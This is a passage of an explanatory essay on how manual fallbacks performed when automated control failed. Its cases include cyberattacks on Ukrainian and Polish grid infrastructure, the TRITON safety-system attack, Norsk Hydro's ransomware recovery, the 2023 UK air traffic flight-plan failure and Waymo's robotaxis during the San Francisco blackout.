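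The converters, backup power and telephones did different jobs and would rarely have failed on the same day by chance. SANS and E-ISAC describe the attack on the converters as "blowing the bridges". The companies had to replace some converters that even the manufacturer could not repair.

The companies shut down their SCADA systems and sent crews to the substations. SANS reported in January 2016 that the crews switched from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo, which serves the area around the capital, restored power to all of its 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 p.m. The three companies took between three and six hours to restore service.

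The crews were able to restore power by hand because the attackers had opened the breakers without damaging them, and because the local controls did not need the computers or converters. ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for such an attack but recovered quickly because they had experience with manual operation. The American team based this finding on staff interviews because it could not independently examine the technical evidence.

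More than two months after restoring power, the companies were still running the substations manually, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025). The fallback therefore required more than the crews' work on the first evening. The companies also had to spare people for weeks of routine switching while dispatchers could not fully see or control the grid.

Attackers struck Ukraine's grid again just before midnight on 17 December 2016, cutting the power at a substation of the national grid company, Ukrenergo. *CRASHOVERRIDE* (Slowik, 2018) reports that the company switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes. The faster start is not surprising, since staff had one substation to deal with instead of dozens.

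### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid. They loaded corrupt software onto some remote terminal units, making them restart endlessly, and deleted all the files on others.

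The regional grid companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. They did not need the RTUs, which carried commands and readings, to generate power. After the attack in Ukraine, SANS had explained that a local grid that loses its SCADA system keeps supplying power until something changes its state, for example by opening a breaker. The attackers in Ukraine opened the breakers before destroying the remote controls, while those in Poland only destroyed the controls.

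That outcome depended partly on what the attackers chose to do. CERT Polska's full report, *Raport z incydentu w sektorze energii 29.12*, warns that they had enough access to put the farms' production at risk. At two sites, they also disabled protective relays. CERT Polska's analysis found that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilized the national grid at the time. An attack on more farms, or one when power supply was tighter, could have had a different result.

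A farm can keep generating after the grid company has lost remote control of it. If the company then needs the farm to reduce its output, for instance because a line is overloaded, it has to find another way to do so. These substations had no staff on site, so someone would have had to drive there in winter to operate them locally.

The farms' connections to the grid companies also show why redundancy gives little protection against an attacker. The substations had a main communication link and a backup, typically a cellular router, but both connected the same RTU, so destroying it made both useless. Many devices still had their factory passwords, and CERT Polska learned that companies in the industry commonly reused accounts and passwords across sites. An attacker who obtained one password could try it at many farms.

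At one wind farm, the cellular router also gave the attackers a path to a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. The router was part of a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites, and the network allowed any device to contact any other. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers used the router to search this network and found a controller at the plant that had its factory password.

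The attackers used this route to stop the plant's industrial controllers and lock them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. Staff first suspected a mistake by maintenance contractors. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded saved copies of the programs, so the outage was short and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

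The plant's staff recovered by repairing the turbine's digital controls rather than by operating it manually, as the Ukrainian staff had done with their equipment. The repair required clean copies of the programs. It started at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. Reloading a controller while attackers still have access is risky because they may be able to stop it again. A local switch that disconnects remote commands would remove that risk for the equipment it controls.

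The attackers also tried to erase the computers of a larger heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. Security software blocked them, so the attack didn't test how well the plant's staff could run it without those computers.

### Would a more automated grid recover more slowly?

Many American experts took the recovery in Ukraine as a warning. E&E News credited the quick restoration to Soviet-era manual controls. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on the bill of that name, senators wrote that the attack "could well have been worse" but that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. Their argument has four parts:

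1. **An attacker can disable remote control at many substations at once.** The attacks in Ukraine and Poland establish this.
2. **People then have to restore power at the substations.** This was true in Ukraine, where the breakers were open and the communication equipment was ruined. It does not follow from the loss of remote control alone, since the Polish farms continued to supply power.
3. **More automated companies have fewer people who can do this work, or people with less practice.** This is plausible, because a company that rarely sends anyone out to operate a breaker has less reason to train staff for it. ICS-CERT, SANS and the Senate committee all treat heavier automation as a weakness, but they give no staff numbers or results from drills.
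4. **Those companies would therefore take longer to restore power.** This follows only if trained people are what limits the speed of recovery, and if the companies are otherwise similar.

The evidence that automation makes it harder to restore power by hand is mostly expert judgement. SANS wrote that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually. Robert M. Lee, who taught at SANS and helped write its report with E-ISAC, told The Christian Science Monitor that if an attack affected more than one region of the US grid, "we couldn't recover that easily." His warning is as much about the size of an attack as about the degree of automation. None of these accounts compares recovery times at more and less automated companies.

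Ukraine is an imperfect example of a grid without much automation. SANS and E-ISAC thought the three companies were attractive targets because dispatchers could open breakers remotely at many substations. That was enough automation for an attacker to cause a blackout, but the companies had kept the local controls and the people who could use them.

Local breaker controls remain common elsewhere too. Maintenance crews need them to test breakers and to keep anyone from energizing equipment while they work on it. Old equipment also tends to stay in service. Tudor (2025) told Congress in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* that industrial control systems often run for 30 to 40 years. But a local control is useful after an attack only if it does not depend on a damaged relay and someone at the company has checked this.

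If most breakers still have working local controls, the number of crews may be the real limit. A rough estimate of the recovery time is:

hours to restore power ≈ substations × hours per substation ÷ crews

If a crew needs one hour per substation, including the drive, ten crews could restore 50 substations in five hours, which is close to what happened in Ukraine. The same ten crews would need 50 hours for 500 substations, however good the local controls were. With 100 crews, it would take five hours again. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the order in which substations have to come back, but it shows why a fallback that worked after a regional attack might not work after a national one.

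The limit on crews only partly rebuts the experts' argument, because automation is one reason a company may employ fewer people in the field. But many utilities keep crews for storms and borrow more from their neighbours. After an attack like the one in Ukraine, these crews would have less to repair than after a storm, since the lines and breakers would be intact. They would need training in switching, up-to-date diagrams and a way to talk to dispatchers, because closing the wrong breaker can kill someone working on the line. An attacker who disables the telephones can therefore delay restoration even at a company with enough crews.

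Automation alone is a poor predictor of how fast a grid would recover from a cyberattack. Better predictors are whether the company has kept independent local controls, how many trained people it can send out, and how many substations each crew would have to cover. A timed drill without SCADA would test these factors more reliably than a comparison with Ukraine's recovery.

### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

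Senator Angus King of Maine and three colleagues introduced the first version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016, less than six months after the blackout in Ukraine. The bill proposed a two-year pilot programme at the US national laboratories. Energy companies could volunteer to work with researchers to find weaknesses in their most critical control systems and evaluate ways to isolate those systems, including analogue devices, other non-digital controls and physical barriers.

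According to the Senate committee's report, the 2019 version authorized $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports to Congress. The working group would evaluate the technology and write a national engineering strategy. The bill gave the government no new power to regulate, so no company would have to keep or install a manual control.

Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020. DOE then set up a task force with members from industry, government and the laboratories. The task force's best-known product is the National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy, which DOE published in June 2022. Under the strategy, engineers should consider cyberattacks from the start of a design and use physical features to limit the harm that a digital failure can cause. It also covers education, tools and the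 protection of old and new infrastructure. The strategy is broader than the original idea but less concrete. It can influence many future designs, but it does not show how much faster a utility recovers if it keeps a particular manual control.

### From a harmful outcome to a physical barrier

Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, traces it to a $300,000 research project in 2016. After years of finding and closing security gaps, the laboratory's researchers had concluded that nobody could close them all. They therefore assume a skilled attacker will get in, and look for a "physical backstop" that prevents or limits the damage.

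The method starts with the outcome a company most needs to avoid and works backwards to the equipment. For example, before an operator connects a generator to the grid, its voltage has to rise and fall in step with the grid's. If the breaker closes when they are out of step, the grid wrenches the rotor towards alignment, which can break the shaft or damage the windings. In the 2007 Aurora test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by opening and closing breakers at the wrong moments. Crews can close an open breaker by hand, but replacing a large generator may take many months.

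Applied to this hazard, the laboratory's four steps might look like this:

1. **Consequence prioritization:** The company decides that losing the generator for a year is an outcome it must prevent.
2. **System-of-systems analysis:** Engineers list everything that can close the breaker or influence when it closes, including the control-room screen, the synchronizing software and a contractor's laptop.
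3. **Consequence-based targeting:** They work out how an attacker would cause the damage. One way is to change the software's limits so that it accepts a mismatch, and then send the command to close.
4. **Mitigations and protections:** They add an electromechanical relay to the wiring that closes the breaker. Its coils measure the voltage on both sides, and its contact completes the circuit only when the two are in step.

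The relay runs no software and has no network connection. An attacker can keep sending commands, but no current reaches the closing coil while the relay's contact is open. Someone would have to rewire or adjust the relay at the plant to bypass it.

Because the relay is an interlock, it can also block connections that operators need to make. After a complete blackout, the grid side of the breaker has no voltage to match, so a simple relay would stop operators from connecting the first generator. The plant therefore needs a bypass, such as a key switch beside the breaker. If the bypass is a command in the control software, the attacker can use it too.

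The laboratory first tried the method with a large utility, Florida Power and Light. Oberhaus reports that the trial changed how the company operated its digital systems, but does not describe the changes or measure their effect. In a later project with a natural gas company, researchers examined thousands of miles of pipeline to see how an attacker could cut off enough gas to affect power stations. They narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. This narrowing is probably the method's main practical advantage, because a company that cannot afford a physical barrier at every site may be able to afford a few.

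Choosing so few sites also means that the method protects only against the outcomes a company ranks highest. The generator relay would not have prevented the blackout in Ukraine, where the attackers only had to open breakers. A company most worried about a long blackout of that kind would need to protect local breaker controls, crew communications and the tools crews use to close a breaker without power.

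## Industrial plants: safety systems and emergency stops

Chemical plants used physical safeguards long before Idaho National Laboratory recommended them for the power grid. A pressurized tank, for example, usually has a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure inside pushes it open. The valve needs no electricity, software or operator. It is typically the last of several safeguards against the tank bursting, and most of the others now run on computers.

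### Layers of protection on a tank

Process engineers call these protections "layers", and each should prevent an accident if the earlier ones fail. In a tank that separates gas from liquid, for example, the pressure rises if the outlet valve closes by mistake, and the tank could explode.

| Layer | What it does as the pressure rises | Does it use software? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control system | Adjusts valves to keep the pressure near its set point | Yes, in most modern plants |
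| Alarm and operator action | Warns a person, who can stop the inflow or vent the tank | Usually, because the alarm often comes from the control system |
| Safety instrumented system | Closes the inlet when the pressure passes a fixed limit | Usually, though some systems use relays |
| Relief valve | Opens under the pressure and releases the gas | No |

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. IEC 61511 is the main international standard for these systems in process plants. A diagram from the standard, which Honeywell (2017) reproduces in training slides, also includes layers that limit harm after an accident, ending with emergency response in the surrounding community.

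Before the 1980s, these safety systems used electromechanical relays for their logic, as Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026). When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted they were suitable. Software was harder to check than relay wiring and easier to change, and a fault could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered it. But programmable systems could report their own faults, handle larger plants and support remote operation. Industry groups worked out rules for using them safely, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 1998 as IEC 61508. Manufacturers use that standard to certify their products, and plant owners follow IEC 61511.

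### How the layers multiply, and what sharing a controller costs

In one of Lundteigen's examples, the outlet valve on a tank closes unexpectedly once a year. The safety instrumented system fails to respond 1 time in 100, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 10. If the two are independent, the expected frequency of dangerous overpressure is:

1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year, or once in 1,000 years

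Now suppose that the plant moves the safety function into the controller that runs the tank, and that a fault in this controller is what closes the valve. The same fault disables the safety function, so its probability of failure is 1:

1 per year × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per year, or once in 10 years

The danger is 100 times greater, although the tank may have the same sensors and valves. This is the worst case, in which controller faults cause every closure of the outlet valve. The valve can also close for mechanical reasons that leave the controller working. If controller faults cause only one closure in ten, the frequency is (0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0109 per year, or about once in 92 years. The shared controller still accounts for more than 90% of the risk, much as shared causes do in the beta-factor model.

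Engineers make such estimates with a method called layer of protection analysis. According to Lundteigen, they can credit the normal control system with reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most, and give it no credit if it started the problem. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, does not accept an operator's response to an alarm as an independent layer of protection if it relies on the control system's sensor and alarm display. According to 2016 slides from the regulator's Health and Safety Laboratory, the response also earns no credit if the operator has other demands on their time.

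Beedle (2020), a safety consultant at the engineering company ABB, argues in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* that these rules can be too strict. The paper describes a vessel whose level and pressure controls run on the same control system. If the whole system failed, most of the plant would probably stop, including the flow into the vessel. A fault that disabled only those two controls would be very unlikely if they used separate input and output cards. Counting the pressure control as a protection layer would let the plant install a safety function that fails up to 1 time in 30, instead of 1 in 120.

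Beedle also questions the standard assumption that each control loop fails dangerously once every ten years. In a plant with 200 loops, that would mean a dangerous failure every couple of weeks, which seems very frequent for a working plant.

Relying on separate cards in a shared controller can be reasonable when the concern is random hardware faults, and overestimating the risk can lead a company to spend money on equipment that adds little safety. But separate cards give no protection if a technician loads a faulty program into the controller or an intruder takes control of it.

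### What IEC 61511 asks about separation

IEC 61511 treats separation as the normal arrangement but does not require it in every case. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, lists the standard's reasons for it. Separation reduces shared failures and makes the safety system easier to assess and protect from intruders. It also lets engineers change the control system, which they do far more often, without affecting the safety system. The guidance describes four common arrangements:

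| Arrangement | What the control and safety systems share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No controllers, networks or engineering computers, and often no suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link between their controllers |
| Integrated | A network and sometimes an engineering computer, but not a controller |
| Common | The controller itself |

In 2017, integrated systems were becoming more common, but few plants had put control and safety functions in one controller. The 61508 Association warns that cyber risk grows with integration. It also notes that suppliers can get independent certification for all four arrangements, so a certificate does not show that the safety system is physically separate.

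According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, the standard forbids the controller and the safety system from sharing a component if its failure would both start the hazard and prevent the safety system from acting. A shared pressure sensor could do this by getting stuck at a low reading. The controller would let the pressure rise, and the safety system would not detect the problem.

When Standards Malaysia adopted the standard's guidelines as *MS 61511-2* (2011), it added a recommendation to use independent networks for control and safety, because the control network allows connections to the business network. In 2017, intruders at a company in Saudi Arabia moved from its office computers to its safety controllers.

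### TRITON: an attack on the safety layer

The attackers targeted a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. Its safety system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. The attackers entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall, then reached the plant's networks and the safety system. They installed malware, now called TRITON, that could change how the safety controllers worked. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

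Each controller had a physical key switch with a "program" position for authorized changes. According to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, staff had left the key in that position while the plant was running and had left the controller cabinets unlocked. E&E News reports that the attackers compromised at least six controllers but could overwrite only those left in program mode. Turning the key out of that position could therefore have prevented the overwriting, even with the attackers already in the network.

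The safety system shut down part of the plant on a Saturday in June 2017. Schneider's specialists tested a controller on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped again while the control room's screens showed nothing wrong. This time investigators widened their search and found the malware. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

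The US indictment of an employee of the Russian institute alleges that the malware caused both shutdowns by accident. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers wanted the safety system to behave unsafely while appearing normal, but bugs in their software produced an anomaly that led the controllers to stop the plant.

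Schneider pointed out that its equipment had shut the plant down as designed, which shows the value of controllers that stop the process when they detect a fault in themselves. But the plant also benefited from the attackers' mistakes. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware could do what its makers intended.

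The June trip was a missed warning, like the blown fuses on the Therac-20. A safety system that trips for no apparent reason may be faulty, but someone may also have tampered with it.

The attackers had also broken into the plant's normal control system, even though it came from a different manufacturer. In the tank example, an attacker with access to both systems could cause the dangerous pressure and stop the safety system from responding. The operator might see only normal readings, which would leave the relief valve as the last protection against an explosion.

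The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks, send data out through one-way gateways and audit the positions of the keys. It also recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key is in the program position. An attacker who controls the screens might be able to hide that alarm, so a lamp wired directly to the key switch would be more dependable. Jeffries and colleagues recommend keeping relief valves and other physical barriers, and note that relay-based safety logic is less exposed to cyberattack. They suggest that plants that keep running while their safety system is not fully working have people watch the process and trigger any emergency shutdown by hand.

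### How emergency stops came to use software

An emergency stop lets a person do what a safety instrumented system does automatically. On a factory machine, it is usually a large red button. Control Design's *How to design safe and functional systems to protect machines* (2023) describes the traditional design, in which a single circuit ran through all the buttons and other safety devices to a master control relay. Pressing any button broke the circuit, and the relay cut the power. A broken wire had the same effect, which made the design fail-safe. However, because all the devices were in one line, finding the one that had stopped the machine took a lot of work.

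ISO 13850 (ISO, 1996) sets out what an emergency stop must do, whatever kind of energy the machine uses. IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines types of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a Category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. An emergency stop can be either type. Braking before cutting the power can be safer for a heavy spinning part that would otherwise coast for a long time.

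The 1997 edition of NFPA 79, the US standard for industrial machinery, required hardwired electromechanical components for Category 0 emergency stops, according to Control Design's *There's safety in machines*. The National Fire Protection Association relaxed the standard in 2002. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) reports that the change allowed safety-rated programmable controllers and let manufacturers connect emergency stops through a safety network, as some European companies already did. An emergency stop button, like other manual controls, could now work by sending a message to a computer.

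Supporters of the change argued that the old rule had made machines more expensive without always making them safer. Factories had to install a second system of relays and wires beside the machine's normal controls, which Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) describes as adding maintenance costs and points of failure. A safety controller needs fewer wires, so there are fewer chances to connect one wrongly. It can also check for faults that a simple circuit would not reveal. For example, if a button has two contacts and only one opens, the controller can stop the machine and report the defect before both contacts fail. Control Design's *What's old and what's new with machine safety* adds that operators can see the status of every button and guard door without extra wiring. Companies could get this information from relay systems too, but doing so required additional parts, so they were tempted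 to leave it out.

Critics object to software mainly because it makes the system more complex. Main and Hayes (2014), in *Insights on ISO 13849-1*, credit modern controls with great advances but warn that a machine may move unexpectedly or fail to stop when its controls fail. Engineers can change a program much more easily than they can rewire a production line, but they can also introduce a mistake more easily. TRITON gave critics another argument because it altered controllers whose only purpose was safety.

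Safety controllers are probably better than hardwired circuits at catching worn contacts and damaged cables, which are common in factories, but hardwired circuits are better protected against programming errors and remote attackers. Machine builders can combine the two approaches by using a safety controller for the emergency stops and keeping a main switch that physically disconnects the power. The main switch may be farther away than the nearest red button, so it can serve as a backup if an emergency stop fails but can't replace the emergency stops.

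### Norsk Hydro's switch to manual operation

Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but an aluminium smelter has to keep running. If the current stays off for several hours, the metal starts to solidify in the production cells. When ransomware struck the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019, it therefore had to find a way to continue production without many of its computers. Norsk Hydro switched to manual operations "as far as possible", Meyer reported in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by 'Extensive Cyber-Attack'* (2019).

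The attack hit Extruded Solutions, which makes aluminium components for carmakers and builders, hardest. Hydro says that its bauxite and alumina, primary metal, rolled products and energy businesses produced at close to normal levels, although they relied on labour-intensive workarounds and manual procedures. The smelters in Norway ran partly by hand to keep the attack from affecting them, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

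| Date in 2019 | Output of Extruded Solutions |
|---|---|
| 21 March | 50% of capacity |
| About 26 March | 70–80%, except for the Building Systems unit, which was almost at a standstill |
| 5 April | About 90% in three units and 75% in Building Systems |

The figures for late March come from Insurance Journal and Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*, and those for April from Claims Journal (2019). Even in April, Norsk Hydro's staff depended on many workarounds that differed from plant to plant, so the company was using a collection of local fallbacks rather than one manual mode.

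Hydro estimated the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner (about $35 million to $41 million). It later put the total at about 800 million kroner. BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* cites a lower estimate of 650 to 750 million from the company's 2019 annual report, mostly for lost sales and system repairs. Insurance eventually covered 712 million. Manual operation clearly limited the losses, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what a complete shutdown would have cost.

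The annual report attributes the lost sales to problems handling orders as well as to reduced production, which may help explain why Extruded Solutions suffered most. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while a components plant has to know which shape, alloy and quantity each customer wants. If those details are on an encrypted server, a skilled operator with a working press still cannot fill the orders. Printed orders and settings would supply the missing information, and long-serving employees might remember how the plant ran before it had the software. However, Hydro's account of the attack credits manual procedures in general and does not mention older staff or paper records, so their contribution is uncertain.

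### What limits long manual operation

Hydro's most affected plants recovered most of their output within three weeks. A company that cannot trust its control system may have to operate manually for much longer. In 2016, Joe Weiss wrote in Control Global's *What would a cyber attack mean to control system recovery* that the US Department of Homeland Security expected full recovery from a cyberattack to take up to six months, even without major equipment damage. Replacing large equipment could take 9 to 18 months. One US utility had operated manually for about four months, with staff stationed at its substations. Recovery was much faster at the Polish heat and power plant, where staff had clean copies of the controllers' programs.

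Many companies may not have a workable plan for manual operation, even for a short period. Weiss quotes Ray Parks, a former Sandia National Laboratories researcher who assessed power plants and refineries. People at every site Parks visited claimed to have a manual backup plan. Parks would then ask who would stand at each location in the plant and when the staff had last tested the plan, and he concluded that "their backup plan is a sham". Weiss had seen the same thing. These are two experts' impressions from a decade ago, not a survey, but managers at any plant can ask the same two questions. Weiss also expected manual operation to get harder as experienced workers retired and plants added more automation.

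Even with enough people and a tested plan, running a hazardous process by hand makes a plant rely more on its safety system. Staff fill Beedle's vessel by hand twice a year, and the standard assumption is that they make a dangerous mistake 1 time in 10, or 0.2 times a year. That is twice the 0.1 failures a year assumed for the automatic control. If they filled it by hand every week and made a mistake only 1 time in 100, they would still make about 0.5 mistakes a year, five times the rate for the automatic control. Beedle considers the standard figures cautious, so the real numbers may be lower. But a plant that switches to manual control after a cyberattack is likely to need its safety system more often, and the attackers may have tampered with that system too.

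## When the manual fallback is too slow for the load

People who take over from a computer may have working controls and the skill to use them, but still fall behind because they do less per hour than the computer did. Fallback capacity is the amount of work people can do per hour without the system. It is a separate limit from the time available before a delay causes harm. An anaesthetist ventilating a patient by squeezing a bag has almost no time to spare, but has enough capacity because there is only one patient. A billing office that has lost its software may never catch up, even with weeks to spare.

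### How a backlog grows

Suppose that tasks arrive at a rate of *a* per hour and people clear *m* per hour. If *m* is larger than *a*, they keep up, apart from short bursts. If it is smaller, the backlog after *t* hours is:

backlog = (*a* − *m*)*t*

If 100 tasks arrive each hour and staff clear 60, the backlog grows by 40 an hour and reaches 160 after four hours. When staff take tasks in order of arrival, a new task waits for the whole backlog ahead of it, which takes (*a* − *m*)*t*/*m* hours. If a task can safely wait *w* hours, delays become harmful after:

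*t* = *wm*/(*a* − *m*)

If tasks can safely wait half an hour, that point comes 45 minutes into the outage. In the table, the same staff clear 60 tasks an hour and only the load changes.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Backlog after four hours | Time until delays become harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Never |
| 100 | 160 | 45 minutes |
| 200 | 560 | 13 minutes |
| 800 | 2,960 | About 2 minutes |

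Doubling the load from 100 to 200 makes the backlog three and a half times as large. Automation often increases the load in this way, because a computer lets an organisation take on more work without hiring more people. A manual fallback that passed its test when the computer was new may be far too slow ten years later, even if nobody has removed a control or forgotten how to use it.

The formula assumes steady rates, but real outages are often worse. More tasks may arrive as people retry or change their plans, and staff may slow down as they tire. Dealing with urgent tasks first protects those tasks but makes the others wait longer.

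### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

Air traffic controllers need to know each aircraft's route before it reaches them. Airlines file flight plans, and a computer at NATS, the company that controls en-route flights over the UK, extracts the part of each route that crosses UK airspace. In a busy hour the computer processes 700 to 800 plans, with peaks of about 900, while people can enter about 60 an hour by hand. These rates come from the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a four-member panel wrote for the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority.

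According to NATS, people did most of this work by hand in the late 1990s, and computers took over most of it in 2004. By 2023, staff entered data mainly to correct the few plans the computer rejected. The control centre at Swanwick in southern England had seven terminals and enough trained people for that limited job. Staff at the other centre, in Scotland, had no training in entering full plans.

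On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the computer received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It failed in four steps:

1. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit point.
2. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. It then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL.
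3. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The software accepted the match, so the aircraft appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived.
4. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers.

A backup computer took over at once. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It received the same flight plan and disconnected itself too, so both were out of action within about 20 seconds.

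The backup was meant mainly to cover hardware failures, and its separate room and power supply suited that purpose. NATS told the panel that a backup with different software would cost too much to develop and test, and that it knew of no other air traffic provider that had one for flight plans. A cheaper safeguard would have been enough. The panel's July 2024 addendum reports that the 2018 version of the software contained a check that would have sent this one plan to staff and let the software process the rest. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had not known it existed. Without the check, staff who could easily have entered one plan by hand suddenly had to enter all of them.

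### Four hours of stored plans

The computer that supplies the controllers' screens held flight plans for the next four hours, so controllers could keep working after the failure. But aircraft change their speed, height and route, and airlines change their departure times, so the stored plans immediately began to go out of date. Staff had to use most of their limited capacity to update flights already in the air. NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand. It saw little benefit in storing more than four hours of plans, since the extra plans would also go out of date.

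At 800 plans an hour, the backlog would have reached 2,960 in four hours, as in the last row of the table above. NATS avoided this by restricting flights:

| Time limit took effect | Flights allowed per hour in UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |

The first limit was about three quarters of expected demand. More aircraft flew than the table suggests, because NATS exempted 365 flights and could not restrict aircraft that were already airborne or had departed from outside the European region. By NATS's count, about 75% of the day's planned flights operated.

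The failure caused no safety incidents, so the manual fallback met the regulator's main priority, but it had far too little capacity to keep people travelling. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, many of them for days, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

Repairs took six hours, partly because of the order in which NATS asked for help. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and reached the site more than three hours after the failure. NATS contacted the supplier at 12:39, over four hours after the failure. The supplier quickly worked out that the faulty plan was still waiting in another system, which sent it back to the computer at every restart. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, less than two hours after the call. If NATS had called at about 09:00, when its first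 restart failed, it might have restored the system just before the limits began. This estimate is optimistic because the checks NATS's engineers had made by 12:39 helped the supplier rule out other causes.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis also depend on people when their software can't reliably choose what to do. A car can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and replies. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant does not take control of the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the car's software can reject the advice. Remote assistance is therefore a weak manual fallback, since it needs both a working network and a working car computer, and it can run out of capacity like any other manual fallback.

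On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was "refining them to match our current scale".

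Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a more detailed account. Some signals were dark from noon, but for hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose sharply, answers took longer, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

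News and official accounts often misreport that number. In its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

The company also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This shows that the software could usually handle a dark signal, but a long queue of requests could still have formed. If one crossing in ten had prompted a request, there would have been 700, which is about one a minute over 11 hours, or nearly 12 a minute if they all came in one hour. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical. Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how long each took to answer, so outsiders cannot calculate the backlog.

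In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can work well on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once, but during a blackout hundreds of cars need help with the same problem simultaneously.

### Blocked ambulances and a second queue

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. At 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was stopping a fire truck from reaching an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

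Waymo has a telephone hotline for such cases, but the surge overwhelmed it too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Emergency workers moved two cars themselves, which is possible only while robotaxis still have driving controls. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved about 60 more.

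In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting requests may have made the delays keep growing. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free particular cars first instead of treating each one separately. Waymo later cited only the backlog in its explanation. Smith also questioned whether a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane has reached a safe condition, and for the ambulance crew it clearly had not.

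Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests they send. At the March hearing, Waymo described a system for ranking problems by urgency and more training for hotline staff. It would not say how many people it had hired to handle surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, state law has required companies like Waymo to ensure that emergency workers can reach a person there within 30 seconds.

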